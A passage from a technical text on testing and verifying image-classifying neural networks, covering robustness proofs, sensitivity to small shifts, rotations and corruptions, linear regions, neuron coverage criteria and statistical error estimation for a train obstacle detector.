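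The competition also included networks that their developers had trained to make proofs easier. The next table shows how many test images such networks classified correctly, and for how many α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer was constant throughout the ball:

| Images | Largest change to any color value | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved constant | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
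|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 level of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At 8 levels, fewer than four in ten images had a proved ball, and training for provability had lowered ordinary accuracy to 57%. The proofs also have a gap, because many tools model the network in exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues note that very close to a boundary, whether a counterexample is valid can depend on numerical details.

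Another approach avoids the search. If a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score *f*(*x*), and the score can change by at most *K* per unit of distance, no change shorter than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can flip the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that feed-forward networks built from standard layers other than attention always have such a limit *K*, but that ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives a valid *K*, but often one so large that the guaranteed distance is tiny. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use layers that keep this product tight. They scaled such networks to between one and two billion weights and raised the share of ImageNet images with a guaranteed Euclidean distance of 1 by up to 8%. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every color value by one brightness level is a change of length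 1.5, which is beyond that distance.

Randomized smoothing has the network classify many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives the guaranteed radius as σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the winning label and must exceed one half. With σ = 0.1 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.23. Ford and colleagues' example gave the same number for the distance to the nearest error behind a flat boundary, but here the majority label cannot change within that distance, whatever the shape of the boundary. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original network, and it is probabilistic because the system can only estimate *p* from a sample.

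More noise allows larger radii but makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers accuracy at small radii. Sun and colleagues therefore used a second smoothed model to set the noise level for each image. On ImageNet, this improved results by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it took about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

### Why the balls cannot cover the space

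Proved balls meet two of the three requirements for a useful division, since a tester can measure whether an image lies inside one and the network behaves uniformly there. They fail the third because there are too many of them to test. A ball that allows changes of up to 8 levels contains at most 17 settings for each color value (the original, 8 above it and 8 below), so it holds at most 17^150,528 of the 256^150,528 possible images. Covering them all takes at least 10^177,000 such balls, or at least 10^296,900 Euclidean balls of radius 1. Faster verifiers would not make testing this many balls practical.

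Dividing the space into a grid leads to the same problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) proposes cells narrower than the *r* of *r*-separation, so that each cell should have a single correct label. Its worked example has only two input values and needs 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. If images of 224 by 224 pixels were separated by 0.18, like those in Restricted ImageNet, a grid of cells that wide would have six cells along each of 150,528 axes, or about 10^117,000 in total. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) uses the same kind of partition and notes that someone has to determine the correct label of each cell.

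Testing only realistic images would exclude nearly all of these, which are static, but nobody can describe the set of realistic images in terms of pixels. Even a much simpler set is too large to cover with samples. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) calculates how much of the region around a high-dimensional sphere is covered by balls centered on sample points. In d dimensions, a trillion balls as wide as the sphere cover at most a fraction 10¹²/2ᵈ of that region, which is less than one part in 10^138 when d is 500.

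Balls around realistic images also exclude other realistic images that are obviously equivalent. Suppose a vertical edge between black and white runs from the top of a photograph to the bottom. If the camera moves so that the edge shifts by one pixel, 672 color values change from one extreme to the other. The new photograph is a Euclidean distance of about 26 from the old one, far outside a ball of radius 1, although a person would see the same scene.

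## How image networks fail under small shifts, rotations and corruptions

A tester would most readily group copies of a single photograph in one class, such as one moved by a pixel, one slightly tilted and one with a little fog. All of them should get the same answer. Experiments have shown that standard convolutional networks do not guarantee this for shifted copies, because a routine step shrinks the data inside the networks. Salay and Czarnecki assumed otherwise when they recommended convolutional networks for tasks where moving an object must not change the answer, writing that these networks "exhibit translational invariance".

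### Why a one-pixel shift matters

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. The resulting feature map has high values wherever the layer detects its pattern, such as a vertical edge. If the image moves one pixel to the right, the feature map does too. A network could therefore return the same answer wherever the object is by stacking such layers and averaging each final map over all positions. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, confirm that this works as long as every layer computes a value at every position.

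Most networks don't, because full-size maps take too much computation. They shrink the maps at several points, typically by keeping every second value in each direction. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows the effect on a row of eight values, using max-pooling, which returns the largest value in a small window. With a window of two values that moves in steps of two, the row

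0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1.

Now shift the row by one place, so that the value that drops off one end returns at the other:

0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, 1, 1.

The average of the result is 0.5 for the first row and 1 for the second, although both contain the same pattern.

Zhang splits max-pooling into two operations to find which one causes the failure. The first takes the larger of two neighbors at every position, which turns the first row into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This output shifts with the input. The second keeps every other value, and this causes the failure because the result is 0, 1, 0, 1 when starting from the first value but 1, 1, 1, 1 when starting from the second. This is called *aliasing*. A signal that varies too quickly for the sampling step takes on a false shape, as when a wheel seems to turn backwards in a film.

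A network's answer is guaranteed to stay the same only when the image shifts by a multiple of the network's combined step, which is the product of the steps in its layers. If a network halves the resolution five times, that means a multiple of 32 pixels. InceptionResNetV2 is deeper and has a combined step of 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

### One-pixel shifts

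Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a network's answer. They took 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and gave six trained networks two versions of each, one pixel apart. In one set-up, both versions were crops of the original photograph. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224-by-224-pixel background and moved it by one pixel. They did not search for a harmful shift, and people could not see the difference.

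In the worst cases, the network's top answer changed for almost 30% of the photographs. The rate depended heavily on the set-up and on how the developers had trained the network. One software library's version of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, changed its answer for 14% of the crops and 29% of the small photographs. Another library's version changed its answer for 6% of the crops and 20% of the small photographs.

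Developers normally train image networks on random crops, so that each photograph appears in many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that this makes the networks robust to shifts only for images similar to the training images. Photographers tend to center their subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups of the dog's face. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for test images that closely resembled training images, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images. A tester who checks shifts only on well-composed photographs will therefore underestimate the problem.

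### Rotations and larger shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of the image size. To measure worst-case accuracy, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image, and counted the image as correct only if the network was right every time. A standard ResNet-50 classified 76% of unchanged ImageNet photographs correctly, 63% after one random rotation and shift, and 31% in the worst case. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard network's accuracy was 93%, 61% and 3%, respectively.

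Trying ten random rotations and shifts per photograph lowered accuracy on ImageNet to 48%. A gradient-based search, the usual way to find harmful pixel changes, lowered it only to 63%. It got stuck because the network's error rises and falls many times as the angle changes. The angles that cause errors also do not form one continuous range. A network can be right at 10 and 20 degrees and wrong at 15, so testing only the ends of a range can miss errors in between.

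Training a network to withstand small pixel changes did not help either. On handwritten digits, that network scored 1% in the worst case, compared with 26% for the ordinary network.

### Noise, blur and bad weather

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test that applies 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 3.75 million test images. The types are grouped into noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation. A network's error rate on noise also indicates how close the decision boundary is. Developers may not train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to show how a network copes with changes it has not seen.

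ResNet-50 gets 24% of the clean images wrong. Zhang measured its average error on ImageNet-C at 61%, ranging from 32% for changes in brightness to 74% for impulse noise, which scatters extreme color values over the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress in relative robustness from AlexNet in 2012 to the ResNets a few years later. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate overall.

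Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) applied the same corruptions to street scenes in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and average precision scores it from 0 to 100 for finding the objects, avoiding false alarms and placing the boxes well. Faster R-CNN, a common detector at the time, scored 36.4 on clean images and 12.2 on average under corruption. In realistic artificial fog of three increasing densities, it scored 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. The score fell gradually, so there is no fog density, comparable to the 130 km/h limit, below which the detector works and above which it fails.

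The size of a change in pixels was a poor guide to the harm it did. Fog and brightness alter nearly every pixel but leave the local structure intact, and they did less damage than impulse noise, which alters only a few. A detector trained on clear-weather driving photographs scored 27.8 on clear scenes, 27.6 on rainy ones and 23.6 on snowy ones. The rainy score is weak evidence about driving in heavy rain because, as Michaelis and colleagues point out, many photographs labeled "rainy" show only wet roads. Darkness had a larger effect. A detector trained on daytime scenes scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night.

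### Repairs

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to blur a signal before thinning it out. Zhang placed a blur between the two operations of max-pooling, replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the example row becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, and its shifted copy becomes 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The results still differ, but both now average 0.75.

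Consistency is the share of cases in which a network gives two shifted crops of a photograph the same answer. In ResNet-50, the strongest blur raised consistency from 89.2% to 91.3%. It also raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%, even though blurring discards information, and lowered the average error on ImageNet-C from 60.6% to 58.1%. The network still changed its answer in 8.7% of cases, so it was not invariant to shifts. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers.

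They attribute this to the units between the blurring steps. Suppose a row contains a single 1 among zeros. After blurring and thinning, it might become 0, 4, 4, 0, and its shifted copy 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, as they should. But if the next unit responds only to values above 5, it responds only to the second row. Blurring prevents aliasing in a network that computes only weighted sums, but ReLU units can reintroduce rapid variation after every blur.

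The surest way to remove a network's sensitivity to shifts is to stop downsampling its feature maps. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without downsampling on the small images of CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant to shifts, with about the same accuracy as an ordinary network of similar design. For larger images, this approach takes too much computation. Zhang estimates that keeping VGG's maps at full size would multiply the computation by 4 in the second block of layers and by 256 in the fifth.

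*Adaptive sampling* still thins the values, but selects which ones to keep based on the data. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced the method for convolutional networks. In Zhang's example, the layer can keep either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1. If it always keeps the candidate with the larger values, it returns 1, 1, 1, 1 for both the row and its shifted copy. Adaptive sampling makes the network exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts if pixels leaving one side of the image return on the other.

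Developers can also change the training data. Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training of their ImageNet network. They also tried a costlier method, which generates ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one that the network handles worst:

| Training | Correct on unchanged images | Correct after a random transformation | Correct on all 775 transformations |
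|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts added | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Adding random transformations during training raised average accuracy under random changes by five points and worst-case accuracy by only 1.5, and it lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image took about six times as long as standard training but did not lower accuracy on unchanged images. When the network also classified several random transformations of each input and returned the most common answer, worst-case accuracy rose to 56%.

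Michaelis and colleagues made an object detector more robust to corruptions by adding to the training set a copy of every image repainted in the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so that the detector would rely less on texture. Its score on corrupted street scenes rose from 12.2 to 17.2, and in the densest fog from 18.7 to 26.2, while its score on clean scenes hardly changed. The researchers report that earlier attempts to train on one type of corruption had not helped with others.

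### Newer networks

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers and combine information across patches. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels start 16 pixels apart, so shifting the image by one pixel changes the content of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) note in *Alias-Free ViT* that vision transformers are even more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks.

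They trained three versions of XCiT-Small, a transformer with 26 million weights whose first layers are convolutional. One was the standard design and one used adaptive sampling. The third was "alias-free": it filters out rapid variation before every thinning step and around every non-linear unit, and it omits the parts of the design that depend on absolute position. The shifts in this comparison wrap around the image, and the last column but one counts an image only if the network is right at all 169 positions within 6 pixels:

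| Version | Accuracy on unshifted images | Same answer after a random whole-pixel shift | Same answer after a random half-pixel shift | Correct at all 169 positions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 487 hours |

The standard transformer changed its answer for about one image in 12 after a random shift, not much better than the ResNet-50 of 2019. The alias-free design nearly removes the effect with almost no loss of accuracy, but training takes seven times as long. Adaptive sampling takes less computation, but it protects fully only against whole-pixel shifts.

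When a real camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the image on one side and a new strip enters on the other, so the shift does not wrap around. Michaeli and Soudry also tested this kind of shift, and the alias-free version again did best, although its design no longer guarantees the result. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that realistic one-pixel shifts still fool networks built for exact invariance to wrapped shifts 11% of the time.

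Much larger training sets have not solved the problem either. *Lost in Translation* includes two large general-purpose image models, OpenCLIP (trained on images paired with text) and DINOv2. These models turn each image into a representation, a list of numbers that other software, such as a classifier, takes as input. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation of about 40% of the test images. A changed representation need not change the final label, so this figure is not comparable with the 8.6% for the standard XCiT-Small.

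Training can remove the effect for one specific kind of shift. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) tests CLIP models, which score how well a text matches an image, on 360-degree panoramas, which still show the same scene after a sideways shift that wraps around. After additional training on panoramas shifted by multiples of 32 pixels, the scores stayed within a set tolerance at seven shifts not used in training, from 110 to 710 pixels. The statistical test applies to the typical panorama, so an individual panorama's score may still change by more than the tolerance.

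### What to report in a test plan

A network's accuracy can stay the same when its input images are altered, even if many individual answers change. Suppose a network classifies 80% of the original images correctly and 80% of the shifted ones. The number of images that go from right to wrong must equal the number that go from wrong to right, but each group could be anywhere from 0% to 20% of all images.

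In Zhang's CIFAR-10 results, a VGG network trained on shifted images correctly classified 93.4% of the unshifted test images and 93.8% of the randomly shifted ones, but it classified two shifted copies of the same image differently 3.4% of the time. The version with the strongest blur was slightly less accurate on shifted images, at 93.2%, but its classifications differed only 1.2% of the time. A tester who compared only accuracy would prefer the first network, although the second is more consistent, which may matter more in a car whose camera records the same pedestrian in many successive frames.

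Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure how often a network changes its answer when an image changes slightly. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding it sideways one pixel at a time, and counts the changes of answer from one frame to the next. Zhang measured a rate of 4.9% for ResNet-50 on the sliding sequences, or about one and a half changes per photograph. Blurring lowered the rate to 3.8%.

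Consistency alone is not enough, because a network that labels every image "empty road" is always consistent. A test plan should report both the average accuracy under each change and the share of images whose predicted label stays the same. The share of images that the network labels correctly in every version tried is also worth reporting, because it allows a direct check of the uniformity hypothesis. Suppose a tester treats each photograph and its 168 shifted copies as one class and tests only the unshifted photograph. The standard XCiT-Small passes for 82.0% of the photographs but is right on the whole class for only 70.9%, so about one passed test in seven comes from a class that contains a failure. For the standard ResNet-50, under the 775 rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues applied, almost six passed tests in ten come from such a class.

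For whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, the tester can run all 169 versions of each test image and does not need the hypothesis. Rotation angles and fractional-pixel shifts cannot all be tested, and because the harmful angles are scattered, testing a finer grid can always reveal a failure that a coarser one missed.

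## Partitions computed from the network itself

A grid of rotation angles can miss failures because the images don't show where the network's behavior changes. Each ReLU unit passes on its weighted sum for some inputs and returns zero for others, and an engineer who has the weights can calculate where it switches. These switching points divide the input space exactly, so nobody has to judge which images look alike.

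### Seven regions from three lines

A *linear region* is the set of all inputs that switch on the same units. Within a region, the layers combine into one affine function. Switching on the same units is an equivalence relation, so every input lies in exactly one region. If each unit counts as a branch in the code, linear regions are the paths in Cantone's definition.

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three units:

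h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The units switch along the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cut the plane into seven regions. The eighth combination, with only h₃ on, cannot occur because x₁ + x₂ cannot exceed 1 if neither is positive. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 0.5, and the network answers "yes" when the output is positive and "no" otherwise.

| Units on | Inputs in the region | Output | Where the answer changes |
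|---|---|---|---|
| none | neither input positive | −0.5 | nowhere |
| h₁ | only x₁ positive, sum at most 1 | x₁ − 0.5 | x₁ = 0.5 |
| h₂ | only x₂ positive, sum at most 1 | x₂ − 0.5 | x₂ = 0.5 |
| h₁, h₂ | both positive, sum at most 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 |
| h₁, h₃ | only x₁ positive, sum above 1 | 1.5 − x₁ − 2x₂ | x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.5 |
| h₂, h₃ | only x₂ positive, sum above 1 | 1.5 − 2x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 |
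| all | both positive, sum above 1 | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 |

Six of the seven regions contain inputs with both labels. In the triangle next to the origin, where h₁ and h₂ are on, the output is −0.3 at (0.1, 0.1) and 0.3 at (0.4, 0.4). Although the network applies one formula throughout the triangle, a tester cannot infer the label at the second point from the result at the first alone.

The engineer can repair this by cutting each region along the line where the network's output is zero. That gives 13 cells, each with a single answer, but the answer may still be wrong in part of a cell. Suppose the requirements put the change from "no" to "yes" at x₁ + x₂ = 0.4 instead of 0.5. The network is then wrong on the strip between the two lines, which lies in the same "no" cell as (0.1, 0.1), where the test passes. The cell borders come from the network's weights, just as the speed function's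 border came from the mistyped 140 in its code.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in the literature that are not equivalent. One of their small example networks has seven regions by the definition above but three by definitions that merge neighboring sets with the same formula. The network in the table has seven regions under all six definitions.

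### How many regions there are

One layer of *n* units with *d* inputs makes at most

C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

regions, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* of the *n* units. For three units and two inputs, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum equals 2ⁿ, one region for every on/off combination. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that even a single layer can approach this number.

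Depth raises the maximum further. Montúfar and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that networks with *L* layers of *n* units, where *n* is at least *d*, can have at least

⌊*n*/*d*⌋^(*d*(*L* − 1)) × [C(*n*, 0) + … + C(*n*, *d*)]

regions, where ⌊*n*/*d*⌋ is *n*/*d* rounded down. With two inputs, a single layer of 40 units makes at most 821 regions, while ten layers of four units can make 2,883,584. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tightened these bounds and gave the first method for counting a network's regions exactly. Their results also indicate that depth can raise the maximum only when the network has more units than inputs.

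Real networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that, before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. The average distance to the nearest region border shrinks in inverse proportion, so a network with ten times as many units has borders about ten times closer. Their theory suggests that the count stays far below exponential after training, and their experiments support this.

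There are still far too many regions to test each one. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 784 separate 8 by 8 patches. Suppose the first layer of a convolutional network has a filter that fits inside such a patch and is active for some patch contents and inactive for others. The 784 units over these patches switch independently because no two share a pixel. Each of the 2⁷⁸⁴ on/off combinations occurs in some image, so the network has at least 10²³⁶ regions, regardless of how its other units were trained.

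Realistic photographs occupy only some of these regions, but almost every photograph probably still has a region to itself. Two photographs share a region only if they put every unit in the same state, and a network can have millions of units. The partition would then be as useless as one that gives every input its own class.

There is also no fast way to count the regions exactly, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard even for a single layer of units, under all six definitions. For two or more layers, it is already NP-hard to decide whether a network has more than one region, and under common assumptions no fast method can even estimate the number to within an exponential factor. Stargalla and colleagues list more than a dozen algorithms, some from 2026, that enumerate or count regions. Any algorithm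 that enumerates regions needs at least one step for each. Several of those listed start in one region and step from neighbor to neighbor, and others cover only a bounded part of the input space.

### Coarser divisions by neuron coverage

Testers have therefore looked for summaries of a network's internal state that take far fewer tests to cover. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of units that at least one test switches on. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer cars, uses neuron coverage to divide the input space, on the assumption that inputs with similar neuron coverage belong to the same equivalence class.

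The network with seven regions is a counterexample. A single test at (1, 1) switches on all three units, which is 100% neuron coverage, but visits only one of the seven regions. A test at (0.6, 0.6) also switches on all three units, yet the outputs for the two inputs are −0.5 and 0.3, which are opposite answers. High coverage is hardly more difficult to reach in larger networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% neuron coverage, and its own tests still found unusual behavior after coverage was complete.

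Later criteria ask for more:

| Criterion | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | each of *k* equal sections of the range that a unit's output covered in training |
| Neuron boundary coverage | outputs above and below that range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | outputs above that range |
| Top-k neuron coverage | each unit at least once among the *k* most active in its layer |
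| Sign-sign coverage | for each pair of units in neighboring layers, two tests that switch both units while the rest of the first unit's layer keeps its state |
| Surprise coverage | each of several levels of difference between a test's internal values and those of the training data |

Neuron boundary coverage resembles a robustness test in avionics, except that the normal range comes from the training data instead of the requirements. It covers only the values a neuron output in training, so an output outside it need not be an error.

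*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) ranks several of these criteria by strength and proves that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage. The stronger criteria take more work to apply. For example, sign-sign coverage compares tests in pairs, and 1,000 tests make almost half a million pairs. If each unit's range is divided into *k* = 1,000 sections, a network of a million units has a billion sections to reach.

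### Coverage and faults

A coverage criterion is useful to testers if test sets that score higher also find more faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined five structural criteria, which measure how much of a network's structure the tests exercise. None had a moderate or stronger positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs (images altered to fool the network) in a test set. A smaller experiment on sign-sign coverage used only one VGG-16 network and one kind of attack, with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images.

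Adversarial images are only one kind of failure. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) instead compared coverage with the number of faults that selected test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage metrics "are not a good indicator of fault detection". One version of surprise coverage had no significant correlation with faults for any dataset or network in the study.

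Researchers have mostly responded to criticism of neuron coverage by proposing better criteria rather than defending it. *NPC* (2022) repeats the critics' point that nobody knows whether activating another neuron makes the network decide in a new way. It adds that coarse criteria miss parts of the network's decision logic, while fine ones need a huge number of inputs. It therefore proposes neuron path coverage, which is meant to follow the paths through the network that produce a decision.

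Another proposal, NLC, measures how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. Its developers listed eight requirements for a good criterion, and by their analysis only NLC met all of them. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that NLC is not a coverage criterion. Its value has no upper limit, so a tester can never reach full coverage. Surprise had the same problem until its developers set lower and upper bounds and divided the range between them into buckets. The developers choose the bounds and the number of buckets, and nothing in the network makes its behavior uniform within a bucket.

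Coverage can still be useful for generating tests. A tool that alters images until they activate new units may find failures, and those failures are real even if the criterion is a poor one. However, a passed test is evidence about other inputs only if DeepTest's assumption holds. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends work on the criteria to language models.

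### Connected areas with one answer

Linear regions are too small to be useful, and cells based on coverage group together inputs that get different answers. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, start from the network's answer instead. They want to certify a camera system that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. Their convolutional network returns a probability for each type of obstacle and one for "no obstacle", and its answer is the label with the highest probability.

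For each label *j*, they define a function that adds up how far the other probabilities exceed *p*ⱼ:

Λⱼ(*x*) = max(0, *p*₁ − *p*ⱼ) + … + max(0, *p*ₖ − *p*ⱼ).

The function Λⱼ is zero exactly when no label has a higher probability than *j*, and all images with Λⱼ = 0 form a cluster. For example, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the function is 0 for the first label and 0.5 for the second.

A cluster may consist of several separate areas. Two images belong to the same area if a path connects them along which Λⱼ stays at zero, so that the network's answer never changes. This is an equivalence relation, and it is transitive because two such paths joined end to end make a third. The chain of tiny steps from a pedestrian to an empty road does not merge these areas, because it has to leave an area at the point where the network's answer changes.

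In the network with three units, the 13 cells join into three areas. One is a band across the plane that contains all the "yes" inputs. The "no" inputs form the other two areas, one on each side of the band. The points (0.1, 0.1) and (2, 2) both get "no", but every path between them crosses the "yes" band.

Calculating complete areas for a real network would be too much work, so Peleska and colleagues build them up from labeled images. They take one image at a time and check whether the network's answer stays the same along a straight line segment to an image already placed. If so, the new image joins that class, and otherwise it starts a new one. The method may split an area by mistake when only a bent path connects its images. For example, (0.7, −1) and (−1, 0.7) both lie in the "yes" band, but the segment between them passes through "no", while a path through (0.5, 0.5) connects them.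 Peleska and colleagues report that unnecessary splits were rare in their experiments and only increase the number of tests.

They tried the method on the MNIST digits because no public collection of railway obstacle images existed. The digits 0, 1 and 2 stood for three types of obstacle, and 3 to 9 for a clear track. A small network classified 98.99% of the validation images correctly. All but 12 of the 60,000 training images fell into five classes: two for the digit 1 and one each for 0, 2 and the clear track. The largest cluster took about three and a half hours.

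With so few classes, testing one image from each would be easy, but the network's answers do not show which images it classified correctly. If the network mistakes a 2 for a clear track, the image may well lie in the same area as thousands of correctly classified 3s and 7s. Peleska and colleagues therefore flag each image as correctly or incorrectly classified. Two images share a class only if both the answer and the flag stay constant along the line segment between them, so the images in a class are either all classified correctly or all misclassified.

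This last condition makes the classes uniform, but nobody can calculate it from the weights. The images along a segment are blends of its two ends, and only the ends have labels. An image halfway between a 3 and a 7 is a faint overlay of both, which might look like neither, or even like a 2. The report also follows the safety standard ANSI/UL 4600 in counting a right answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason, so the flag depends on an explanation of each answer too. As with Hamlet and Taylor's homogeneous classes, the tester has to know whether the network's answer is right before placing an image in a class.

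### A statistical test built on the classes

Peleska and colleagues use the classes to estimate how often the network misses an obstacle, and do not claim that one test per class is enough. Each class has some probability that a random image falls into it. The chance of a dangerous error is roughly the sum of these probabilities over all classes of missed obstacles, plus the probability that an image belongs to a class nobody has found yet. Adding the second term treats every unknown class as dangerous.

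The tester draws several batches of random images, each large enough to contain at least one image from every known class, and calculates the share of missed obstacles in each batch. The mean of these shares is the estimate, and their spread gives an upper confidence limit. This mean equals the number of missed obstacles divided by the number of images, the same estimate a plain random sample without classes would give. The classes determine the batch size but do not make the estimate more precise.

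A plain sample would need at least 367,702 obstacle images to estimate an error rate of about 4% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points and 99.9% confidence. Peleska and colleagues object to plain sampling because images that look varied to people may not be varied for the network, so a tester cannot justify treating them as independent. Requiring the sample to include every known class addresses part of this objection, but it cannot show that the images represent what a train's camera will see.

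The batches may have to be large too. In an invented example, Peleska and colleagues assume ten types of obstacle with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. For each combination they assume three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, which makes 330 error classes. If 2% of images are misses and 2% are false alarms, each class contains about one image in 8,250. A tester would need about 52,600 random images, on average, to see every class at least once. Seven batches of that size contain as many images as the plain sample.

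The weak point of this approach is undiscovered classes. In the MNIST trial, the network missed 6 obstacles among the 60,000 training images (0.01%) but 52 among the 10,000 test images (0.52%). Estimating the miss rate from the training images alone would have given a figure about 50 times too low.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, had earlier proposed a check for missing classes. They assume one more class with a certain probability, calculate how many samples would almost certainly include it, and draw that many. If no new class turns up, they conclude that the original set is complete. But this only makes it unlikely that they missed a class at least as probable as the assumed one, and many rarer classes could together cause a considerable number of errors. The later report replaced the calculation with simulations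 and kept the term for unknown classes.

Gleirscher and colleagues consider a 4% error rate acceptable for obstacle detection on a train because of the surrounding design. Each detection module combines a neural network with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either does. If each misses 4% of obstacles independently, the module misses 0.16%. The train brakes if its three modules disagree, so an obstacle goes unnoticed only if all three miss it. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, that happens about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, well below the limit of 10⁻⁷.

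This calculation depends on the failures being independent. If the three modules always missed the same obstacles, the rate would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than a thousand times the limit. To check independence within a module, Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether its two channels rely on the same pixels. However, two channels can use different pixels and still miss the same obstacle, such as a person in gray clothes standing on gravel.

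## Searching for the points where a network's answer changes

Calculating the full area in which a network gives one answer takes too much work, but a tester can still search for its edges. The speed warning needed no search because its requirements put the edge at 130 km/h. No requirement specifies which pixel changes turn a handwritten 5 into a 6, and the network's own edge depends on weights learned in training.

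### Required and learned boundaries

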